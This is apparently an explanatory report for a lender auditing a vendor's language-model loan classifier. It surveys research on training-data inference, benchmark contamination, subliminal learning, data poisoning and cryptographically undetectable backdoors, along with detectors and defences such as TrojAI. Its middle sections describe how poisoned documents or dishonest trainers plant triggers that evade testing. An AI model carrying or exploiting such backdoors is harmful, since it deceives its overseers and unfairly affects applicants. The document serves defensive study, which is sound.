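A low false-positive rate can also mislead when few of the candidates are members. Suppose a method finds 66.3 per cent of members with 1 per cent false positives, and the lender tries it on 10,000 texts. If half are members, it will correctly flag 3,315 and wrongly flag 50. If only 100 are members, it will correctly flag 66 and wrongly flag 99, so most of the texts it flags will not be members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision fell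 well below its published near-perfect level when members were rare and the builder had taken ordinary steps to prevent memorisation. It recommends using the method to rank items by how likely they are to be members, not to identify definite members.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual methods can't prove to a court that a model was trained on particular data. To show that an accusation is unlikely to be false, the accuser would have to know how often the test gives a positive result for models trained the same way but without that data. Nobody outside the developer knows the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model many times would cost too much anyway.

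They propose a way for data owners to get better evidence by planning ahead. Before publishing a file, the owner picks one of 1,000 random strings and hides it in the text. A model that wasn't trained on the file would assign that string the highest probability of the 1,000 only once in 1,000 times. Watermarks in the text can serve a similar purpose. The lender can't use either method on data that someone else published years ago.

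If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is also good evidence that it was trained on the passage, but failure to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest to extract of the 713 texts they had correctly identified as training data would take more than 230,000 attempts.

### Testing whether a model knows the order of the questions

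A contaminated model may have learned the order of the questions as well as the questions themselves. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test with a known false-positive rate. If the order of the questions in a benchmark is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order. The basic test has four steps:

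1. Join the questions together in their published order and add up the log probabilities that the model gives to the tokens.
2. Shuffle the questions and do the same, and repeat this m times.
3. Count the shuffled versions that score higher than the published order.
4. Calculate p = (that number + 1) / (m + 1), and report contamination if p is below a threshold chosen in advance.

Suppose the published order of a benchmark scores −5,210, and only two of 99 shuffled versions score higher. Then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

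With 99 shuffles, p can never be lower than 0.01, and the published order has to beat almost every shuffle. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to divide the benchmark into blocks and shuffle the questions within each one. For each block i they calculate

sᵢ = (score of the published order) − (average score of the shuffled orders)

and use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. If four blocks have differences of 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and 1.8, the average is 1.4 and its standard error is about 0.39. This gives t = 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.02. Real tests use many more blocks.

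Oren and colleagues tried the method on a model with 1.4 billion weights after adding benchmarks to its training data. The method reliably detected benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. They then tested four public models and found little sign of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on models with 7 billion weights and a stricter threshold of 0.001, and found contamination in every model except the base version of Gemma.

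If a benchmark's questions are sorted by topic or difficulty, even a model that wasn't trained on it might assign a higher probability to the published order. The test also requires log probabilities.

### What has overtaken the test

The shuffling test detects a benchmark only if the model saw it in its published order. Rewritten questions are now a greater concern. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models with open data, for differently worded examples that would teach a model to solve a test question. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming contests. They searched all of the data from later training but only 1 per cent of the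 pretraining data. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5 per cent of these examples.

Such examples can raise scores considerably. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on rewritten questions from a reasoning benchmark, at about the rate they had found in real data, accuracy on the benchmark's other questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In their wider experiments, the gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks, so the models had learned the particular test. This evidence is weaker for the reasoning benchmark, because the model scored close to chance on the related one even before fine-tuning.

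Newer training methods can make it harder to detect what data a model was trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that ten detection methods became weaker or fell to near chance on models trained to reason step by step. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether methods could detect questions a model had practised on during reinforcement learning, in which the builder rewards good answers. Existing methods performed close to chance, and the paper's own method improved the AUC by up to 30 per cent.

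Where the training data is open, a search by meaning has therefore replaced the shuffling test. Closed models have no equally good replacement, so the safest course is to test them with unpublished questions. The lender can write plenty of these from its records of which past borrowers repaid their loans. Neither the vendor nor the developer can have trained on those records unless the lender shared them.

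### How much would it help to see the data?

If the developer let the lender search its training data, the lender could find out whether the public loan records were there and how much Polish text remained after filtering. The lender could also try training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an outsider who has the data but not the model can get useful estimates by training a substitute of the same general design. The estimates were unreliable when the substitute had a different design.

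But problems in the data aren't always visible to someone reading it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. The experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it, goes as follows:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
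2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat, although its training data never mentioned animals. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in the open-weight Qwen 2.5 7B. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and Qwen learned almost nothing from numbers that GPT-4o had generated.

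Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They reproduced it with more animals, and in one trial the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. But when they gave the model a different standing instruction during questioning than during training, the share was no higher than about 20 per cent. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Their explanation may not apply to the OpenAI models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

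Other researchers have found stronger versions of this effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that a hidden preference passed between models from different developers and survived 11 methods of checking or cleaning the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that an ordinary audit of the data would miss the signal. They found a possible trace of it in how the data changes a model's weights during training, but an auditor would need both the weights and the data to look for it.

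Many developers now train on text that other models wrote. If one of those models had a bias that a lender wouldn't want, version 3.1 could have learned it even if no sentence in its training data expressed it.

### The 250-document result

Someone might also deliberately add harmful examples to the data, which is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model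 produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. In another experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor.

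Later work shows that the figure of 250 documents doesn't hold for every attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to get models that operate a computer to run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the model with 4 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, and the model with 600 million weights did so on 13.1 per cent. With the other trigger, the larger model did so on only 10.5 per cent. The attack still worked occasionally when the researchers cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens.

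For some kinds of harm, the share of poisoned data does matter. Draganov and colleagues found that their hidden preference depended on the share of poisoned examples and not on the number. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning damages a model's general ability to predict text, and found that

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse at everything therefore needs far more text than one who wants it to misbehave after a single phrase.

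The poisoned text also has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that about 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant text on ordinary web pages would survive collection and filtering. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one large open dataset. They also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models were more vulnerable, so a buyer can't judge a model's risk from its size.

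No developer can read enough of its training data to rule out poisoning. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion tokens, which would take one person about 1,500 years to read without a break. Developers have to rely on automatic filters, which can miss even the text they are designed to catch. Olmo 3's developers used the standard method to remove benchmark questions from their data, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found almost half of one benchmark word for word in one of the training sets. The developers have since corrected the error.

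The vendor's loan records should be easier to audit, since there may be only tens of thousands of them, all in the same format. An auditor could look for duplicates, impossible values and groups of borrowers with suspiciously similar outcomes. If the lender can negotiate access to only one dataset, it should choose this one and have an independent auditor read the files to protect the borrowers' privacy. The auditor would still need evidence that the vendor trained on these files, which cryptographic proofs of training are meant to provide.

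## Testing behaviour, and what tests cannot rule out

The lender can also test the sorter without relying on its history, by running the lender's old applications through it and checking the decisions. This works well for measuring ordinary accuracy, but less well for finding rare failures. If the assumptions behind modern cryptography hold, a supplier can hide some failures from any test a buyer could run.

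### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the lender tests 3,000 applications and the sorter decides 93 per cent of them correctly. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. A serious failure here means an approval that no member of staff would have given, such as a large loan to somebody with no income. Serious failures need a different calculation, because the lender hopes to see none.

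If the sorter fails seriously on a share p of applications, it passes each test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

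p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. At a lender that handles 30,000 applications a year, a rate just under that limit would mean about 30 serious failures a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the lender would need about 3 million clean tests, equal to 100 years of applications. If the true rate were one in a million, 3,000 tests would find no failures 99.7 per cent of the time.

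The limit of 0.1 per cent applies to applicants as a whole. If only 150 of the 3,000 were self-employed, the limit for them is 3/150, or 2 per cent. The tests also have to be independent. A lender could make 3,000 tests by rewording each of 30 applications 100 times, but if the sorter treats all versions of an application alike, the lender has run only 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 10 per cent.

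### When the bound stops applying

The calculation assumes that future applications will resemble the tested ones. Suppose the sorter approves everybody who lives on several short-term jobs, whatever they earn, and the test set contains no such people. If the lender then advertises to them and they become 5 per cent of its applicants, up to 5 per cent of its decisions could be serious failures, 50 times the limit it calculated. Tests of whether the sorter predicts repayment leave out some applicants from the start, because the lender has no repayment records for people it refused.

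The bound does not help when somebody chooses the inputs. Suppose the sorter approves any application with a certain ten-digit number in the reference field. An applicant who knows the number will be approved every time, but 3 million random tests would have only a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it, because each test has a 1 in 10 billion chance of matching.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier, then checks its accuracy on applications it has held back. The company could still build in a backdoor and sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to guarantee approval. The bank might look for the backdoor by making small changes to old applications and watching for reversed decisions.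 That would catch a carelessly designed backdoor, but the paper proves that one can be designed to evade every test of this kind.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Their definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two ways of training a classifier. An honest trainer takes the data and returns a classifier. A dishonest trainer also returns a classifier but keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the dishonest trainer's classifiers from the honest trainer's. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This excludes exhaustive searches, which can take longer than the age of the universe on large problems.

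Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier in a way that a tester with black-box access cannot detect, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof uses digital signatures, like those that let the vendor check its download. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. Finding such an input without the private key would mean forging a signature, so a tester can't expect to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The backdoored model therefore scores as well as the original on any test set the lender can assemble. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help anyone produce a new one without the key, so the key would stay valuable even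 after many customers had used the service.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any network there is another of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but has a zero gradient ∂L/∂w, which training uses to update the weights, for every weight and every loss. Fine-tuning would not change such a network, though a lender that tried it would notice that nothing had changed.

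The signature method doesn't hide the backdoor from somebody who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues have a different result for white-box access, which covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In both, the first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and training procedure, and tampers only with the source of those numbers. The numbers contain a secret pattern, but they look random to anyone without the key.

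For one kind of network, finding the pattern would mean solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. For the other kind, finding the pattern would be at least as hard as finding a group of mutual friends that somebody has hidden in a large random network of acquaintances. Unlike the signature backdoor, these backdoors are easy to copy, because someone who sees an application before and after the alteration can work out how to alter any other.

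These results also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. A training method might guarantee that no small change to an application can reverse a model's decision. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's models, small changes can reverse every decision the backdoored model makes, yet no efficient inspection can distinguish it from a model with the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it might contain a backdoor.

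### Models that only appear to have learned

A supplier could also deliver a model that has learned nothing beyond its training examples. In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022) consider a tester who has the model's complete code and all the training examples with their correct answers. The model gets every training example right, but it is equally likely to be right about every new input or to do no better on new inputs than a coin toss. They prove that, for certain specially constructed tasks, no efficient procedure can tell which is the case with more than two-thirds accuracy.

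The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong cryptographic tool that scrambles programs. If two programs of the same length and speed always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled copy came from. In the constructed tasks, every valid input contains a signature. An inspector has seen only the signatures in the training examples, and the scrambling prevents him from learning how the program treats inputs with any other signature.

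They also prove a weaker version that needs no unproved assumption. If the tester's running time has a fixed limit, such as the cube of the input's length, a trainer with enough extra time can build a model that passes for an accurate one. The proof works whether or not the permanent, a function of matrices, is hard to compute.

Both results require that the tester can't get fresh data. Ten new yes-or-no cases with known answers would expose a coin-tossing model 99.9 per cent of the time. The lender has thousands of unseen records, so nobody could fool it in this way about its ordinary loans. Moitra and colleagues study cases where new data is expensive or slow to collect. In one of their examples, a drug company publishes a model that recommends one of two treatments, based on a large trial that nobody can afford to repeat. The company makes the model wrong for one group of patients because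 it hopes to sell them a third drug. The lender would be in a similar position with a new kind of loan if it had to wait ten years to learn who had repaid.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot detect

The white-box backdoors of 2022 stay hidden only because testers have limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, in some deep networks, backdoors can stay hidden even from a tester who has unlimited computing power and can see every weight. A dishonest trainer's models follow almost the same probability distribution as an honest trainer's, so the tester can do little better than guess which trainer produced a given model.

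They measure how close the two distributions are by the total variation distance:

d(P, Q) = ½ × sum over all possible models of |P(model) − Q(model)|

P and Q are the probabilities that the honest and the dishonest trainer, respectively, produce a given model. For weights that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose there are only three possible models, which the honest trainer produces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the dishonest one with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. If a tester receives one model that is equally likely to come from either trainer, the best possible guess about which trainer produced it is right with probability (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55 per cent.

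This backdoor has the opposite effect to the earlier ones. Instead of using a small change to reverse an output, the holder of the key can take any input and find a different one that produces almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that someone could use this to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. They define the strength of the backdoor as

strength = (smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest difference that the key holder gets)

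A strength of 1 or less means the key is useless, because an outsider can do at least as well without it. If an outsider can get two outputs to within 0.01 of each other and the key holder can always get them to within 0.00001, the strength is 1,000.

The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer is a fixed grid of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It turns the n numbers of the input into a smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
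2. The remaining layers roughly preserve differences. Two similar inputs to these layers can't produce very different outputs, and two different inputs can't produce very similar ones. A number β measures how much the layers distort differences.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 255.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the distance between the honest and dishonest distributions is then at most about √(m/n), and the strength is at least about

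2^(n/m) / (β · √(nm))

With 10,000 input numbers and a first layer that reduces them to 100, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about 10²⁷/β. The strength depends on the cryptographic assumption that outsiders cannot solve lattice problems, but undetectability here needs no such assumption.

The backdoor is so hard to detect because honestly trained models have the same weakness. A random first layer of this shape almost always maps some pairs of inputs to nearly the same output, and the number of such pairs varies little from one layer to another. The main difference is that the dishonest trainer knows how to find a pair. A tester with unlimited time could find the pairs too, but that would not show that the trainer was dishonest, since an honest trainer's model would also have them.

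Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a quick test that detects a slight trace of the backdoor, beating guessing by an amount of the order of √(m/n). The test is little use to a lender with one model, but someone who could examine hundreds of models from the same trainer might combine enough weak evidence to detect the backdoor.

The experiments so far are small. In one, with 100 inputs and a single layer of 10 outputs, the key holder achieved a difference of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The smallest difference achieved by any of three other algorithms was 0.03, almost 200 million times as large. But this backdoor was stronger than the theorem allows for, and at that strength a tester with unlimited computing power could tell models with the backdoor from models without it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient testers still couldn't, but they haven't proved it.

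They also built a network that reduces small pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Without the constants, their formulas give a distance of 0.57 and a strength well below 1 for a network of this shape, so the theorem guarantees very little about it. The network sorted the pictures into ten types with about 89 per cent accuracy, which shows that a network meeting the constraints can do a simple task.

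### How far the theorems reach

The white-box theorems cover networks that few companies would sell. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 framework applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the framework left the question open for models in general. The theorems therefore do not cover the lender's sorter, which is a fine-tuned language model with many layers, all of which the developer trained.

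| Result | What the tester sees | Models covered | Does it cover the loan sorter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (2022) | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Yes, if the lender uses the hosted version |
| Random-number backdoor (2022) | All weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | No, it has many trained layers |
| Imitated learning (2022) | The code and training data, but no fresh data | Models for specially constructed tasks | No, the lender has fresh data |
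| Statistical backdoor (2026) | All weights | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | No, its first layer is trained and it has only three possible outputs |

The number of outputs matters because of the second constraint. A sorter that labels each application "approve", "refuse" or "refer" must give many different applications the same output, so its later layers can't preserve the differences between them. For the same reason, Bogdanov and colleagues had their clothing network produce a long list of numbers for each picture and left the final classification to a separate program.

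One of the 2022 constructions, the backdoor based on lattice problems, also turned out to give its owner no real advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that its strength is less than 1, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently find more effective alterations than the key provides, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands. A bank using such a model would remain at risk, because any applicant with enough skill could manipulate it.

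Researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but with limitations. One method from 2024 uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the models without a backdoor in that work must contain scrambled programs, which no ordinary developer would include. Another method builds cryptographic operations into a language model's weights, so that no efficient tester can trigger the backdoor even with white-box access. However, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, this method doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence from someone who inspects the weights.

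The lender therefore benefits from paying for a copy of the sorter on its own machines. A signature backdoor in the hosted version could evade any test the lender runs, but no practical construction provably hides a backdoor in a model like this one from someone who has the weights. A backdoor could still be hard to find, depending on how well practical detectors work.

### Backdoors planted through the training data

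All these backdoors require the trainer's cooperation, because someone has to choose the random numbers or alter the model directly. An outsider who plants documents on the web, as in the 250-document experiments, can influence the model only through its data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor can't have the same kind of cryptographic protection if the attacker's secret reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples.

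Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. Blocking individual triggers doesn't help if the attacker can keep making new ones, so a defender needs to recover the rule. The proof starts from the fact that training the backdoored model teaches it the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers about as well as the attacker's does. If the rule is too complicated for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's model can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work on new triggers.

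The errors carry over in a simple way. Let ε₁ be the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails to fire, and ε₀ the share of ordinary inputs on which it fires by mistake. The defender's copy of the rule is then wrong with a probability of at most

ε₁ × (share of inputs that are triggers) + ε₀ × (share that are not)

If the backdoor misses 5 per cent of triggers, misfires on 2 per cent of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, the defender's copy is wrong at most 3.5 per cent of the time.

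Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples. In the results below, each side's examples included 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

| What sets off the backdoor | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position in a list of 16 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
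| A secret calculation using all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern in the choice of words | 90% | 88% |

With the secret calculation, the models correctly recognised 82 to 87 per cent of the attacker's training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule, so the attacker couldn't use the backdoor and the defender couldn't reconstruct it.

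The defender's main difficulty is getting the labelled examples. A lender that has never seen a trigger has none, and the theorem doesn't provide any. Kaneko suggests finding them by deliberately trying to break the model or by investigating an incident. He also tried an existing search tool, which used the weights to propose likely triggers, and labelled each proposal by whether the backdoor fired. For backdoors that needed one or two particular phrases, the defender did as well with these examples as with perfectly labelled ones. For three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten it usually failed even with 10,000. The tool had an advantage in these trials, because it was given the response the backdoor would produce. With a loan sorter, that response might not be hard to guess, since an applicant would presumably pay for an approval.

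The theorem also assumes that the attacker put no secret information into the model by any other route. It therefore does not cover an attacker who writes the poisoned texts to fit a secret key, edits the weights, or controls the random numbers. The vendor could do all of these things, so Kaneko's result restricts outsiders who tamper with the data much more than it restricts a dishonest vendor.

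### Checking each application as it arrives

A lender doesn't necessarily have to decide whether the whole model is sound. It may be enough to recognise a suspicious application when it comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model and the distribution that inputs come from.
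2. Chance picks an input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender had unlimited computing power, the outcome would depend on how flexible the family of possible models is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the family contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, the family of rules that approve everyone above some income has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can refuse the richer of two applicants and approve the poorer. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the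 VC dimension multiplied by ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the product is 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins.

The defender wins by predicting what the model's answer to the new input should be from a small sample of its answers to other inputs, then repeating this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. A rare backdoor is easier to catch this way because the samples are less likely to include answers the backdoor has changed.

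This defence works with realistic computing power for any family of models that an efficient procedure can learn. Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a defence as quick as running the tree once, if all inputs are equally likely. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that the family of all programs of moderate size has no efficient defence if indistinguishability obfuscation and another standard cryptographic tool are possible. Large neural networks can imitate such programs, so a general guarantee for them seems unlikely.

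The game also favours the defender because the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. The company in the bank example does choose the trigger, since it designs the alterations it sells.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor, whether or not anyone can detect it, to washing hands without first checking for germs.

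The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed a defence called smoothing. The user makes several copies of an input, adds a little random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. If the backdoor depends on a very small alteration, the noise disrupts it. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger alterations. A trainer who wants to favour one applicant can also corrupt the answers for every application similar to hers, without noticeably affecting the model's overall accuracy. Averaging over similar applications would then give the corrupted answer.

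Goldwasser and colleagues instead ask the model about random inputs that may be nothing like the one in question. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To work out 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 62, and asks three questions:

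1. 37 + 62, which gives 99.
2. 45 − 62, which gives 83, because −17 wraps round past zero.
3. 99 + 83, which gives 82, the correct answer to 37 + 45.

Each answer has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so the final result is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Someone who had corrupted the program's answer to 37 + 45 would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks the program that question.

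A similar method works for scores that depend on the inputs in a nearly linear way, meaning that each extra unit of income, for example, always adds about the same number of points. The method estimates an applicant's score from the model's scores for two random points that lie on a straight line with the applicant's details. If those points are 3 and 5 steps from the applicant and score 62 and 66, the score rises by 2 points a step, so the applicant's score should be 62 − 3 × 2 = 56. The method returns 56 even if a backdoor makes the model give this applicant 90. It repeats the calculation with other points and takes the median, in case one of the points has a corrupted score.

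This method needs no information about the model's weights or training. The model has to be accurate on most inputs, but the user can check that with an ordinary test. The user only has to take on trust that the true scores are close to linear and that inputs are spread evenly over the range of possible values. A dishonest supplier has no control over either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for scores that follow a more complicated polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no decisions, including those that a small decision tree could make.

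They guarantee an answer that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. The answer could still be wrong for a particular applicant and harm her, but the supplier couldn't have targeted her.

This method loses precision. In the basic version for linear scores, the result is guaranteed to within δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of details in each application. If an application has 30 details and the lender can tolerate an error of 6 points, the model's scores must usually be within 0.01 points of the truth. Goldwasser and colleagues' improved version loses somewhat less precision and prevents an attacker from pushing scores systematically up or down, but requires stronger assumptions about the errors in the true data.

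No such method can work for every kind of task. If the right answers follow no pattern, testing the model on other inputs gives no information about the one in question, and cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one. The lender also couldn't apply the existing theorems directly to the sorter, because real loan applications aren't spread evenly over all possible values and the sorter reads letters as well as numbers.

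The lender may not need the theorems in the case where they come closest to applying. If repayment depended on 30 details in a nearly linear way, a lender with thousands of past loans could fit its own simple scoring formula without an outside supplier. Staff could then read every application on which the formula and the sorter strongly disagreed. This wouldn't prove that the sorter is free of backdoors, but to avoid this review, an applicant who had bought a secret alteration would also have to score well on a formula that the vendor never touched.

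## Searching a model for hidden behaviour

If the lender pays for a copy of the sorter, it can search the weights for signs of a backdoor instead of waiting for a test application to trigger one. The impossibility theorems show that no search can find every backdoor, so the value of searching depends on how often practical detectors succeed on models like the sorter.

The largest trial of such detectors was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the results. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. The programme concentrated on cases like the lender's, where a finished model arrives without its training data.

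### How TrojAI tested detectors

The US standards institute, NIST, ran the tests. The evaluation team built 19,264 models and put a backdoor in about half of them. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights. Research teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and return the probability that it has a backdoor. Most rounds divided the models into three sets:

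1. NIST published the training set with labels, so that teams could see which models had backdoors and build their detectors.
2. It kept the test set secret. Teams sent in their detectors about twice a day at most, and NIST ran them on machines with no network connection.
3. It also kept back a holdout set to check for overfitting. A team that saw its test score after every attempt could keep adjusting its detector until it suited that particular test set, and would then do worse on the holdout models.

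The main metric was the AUC, which here is the chance that a detector scores an altered model higher than a clean one. A buyer also needs a threshold for flagging a model, and a good AUC doesn't provide one. If a detector gave every altered model 0.40 and every clean one 0.39, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but a buyer who flagged only models scoring above 0.5 would miss every backdoor.

The programme shrank its training sets over time, from 1,000 models in the first image round to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024, so that detectors would rely less on labelled examples. The lender has only the sorter, so it has no set of labelled models on which to train a detector.

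### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. One team's version worked as follows:

1. For each layer, calculate summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the layer's singular values.
2. Do this for many models already labelled clean or altered, and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart.
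3. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

Singular values measure how strongly a layer's grid of weights stretches its input in each of several main directions. They don't change if somebody reorders the layer's units. One figure that summarises them is the stable rank:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

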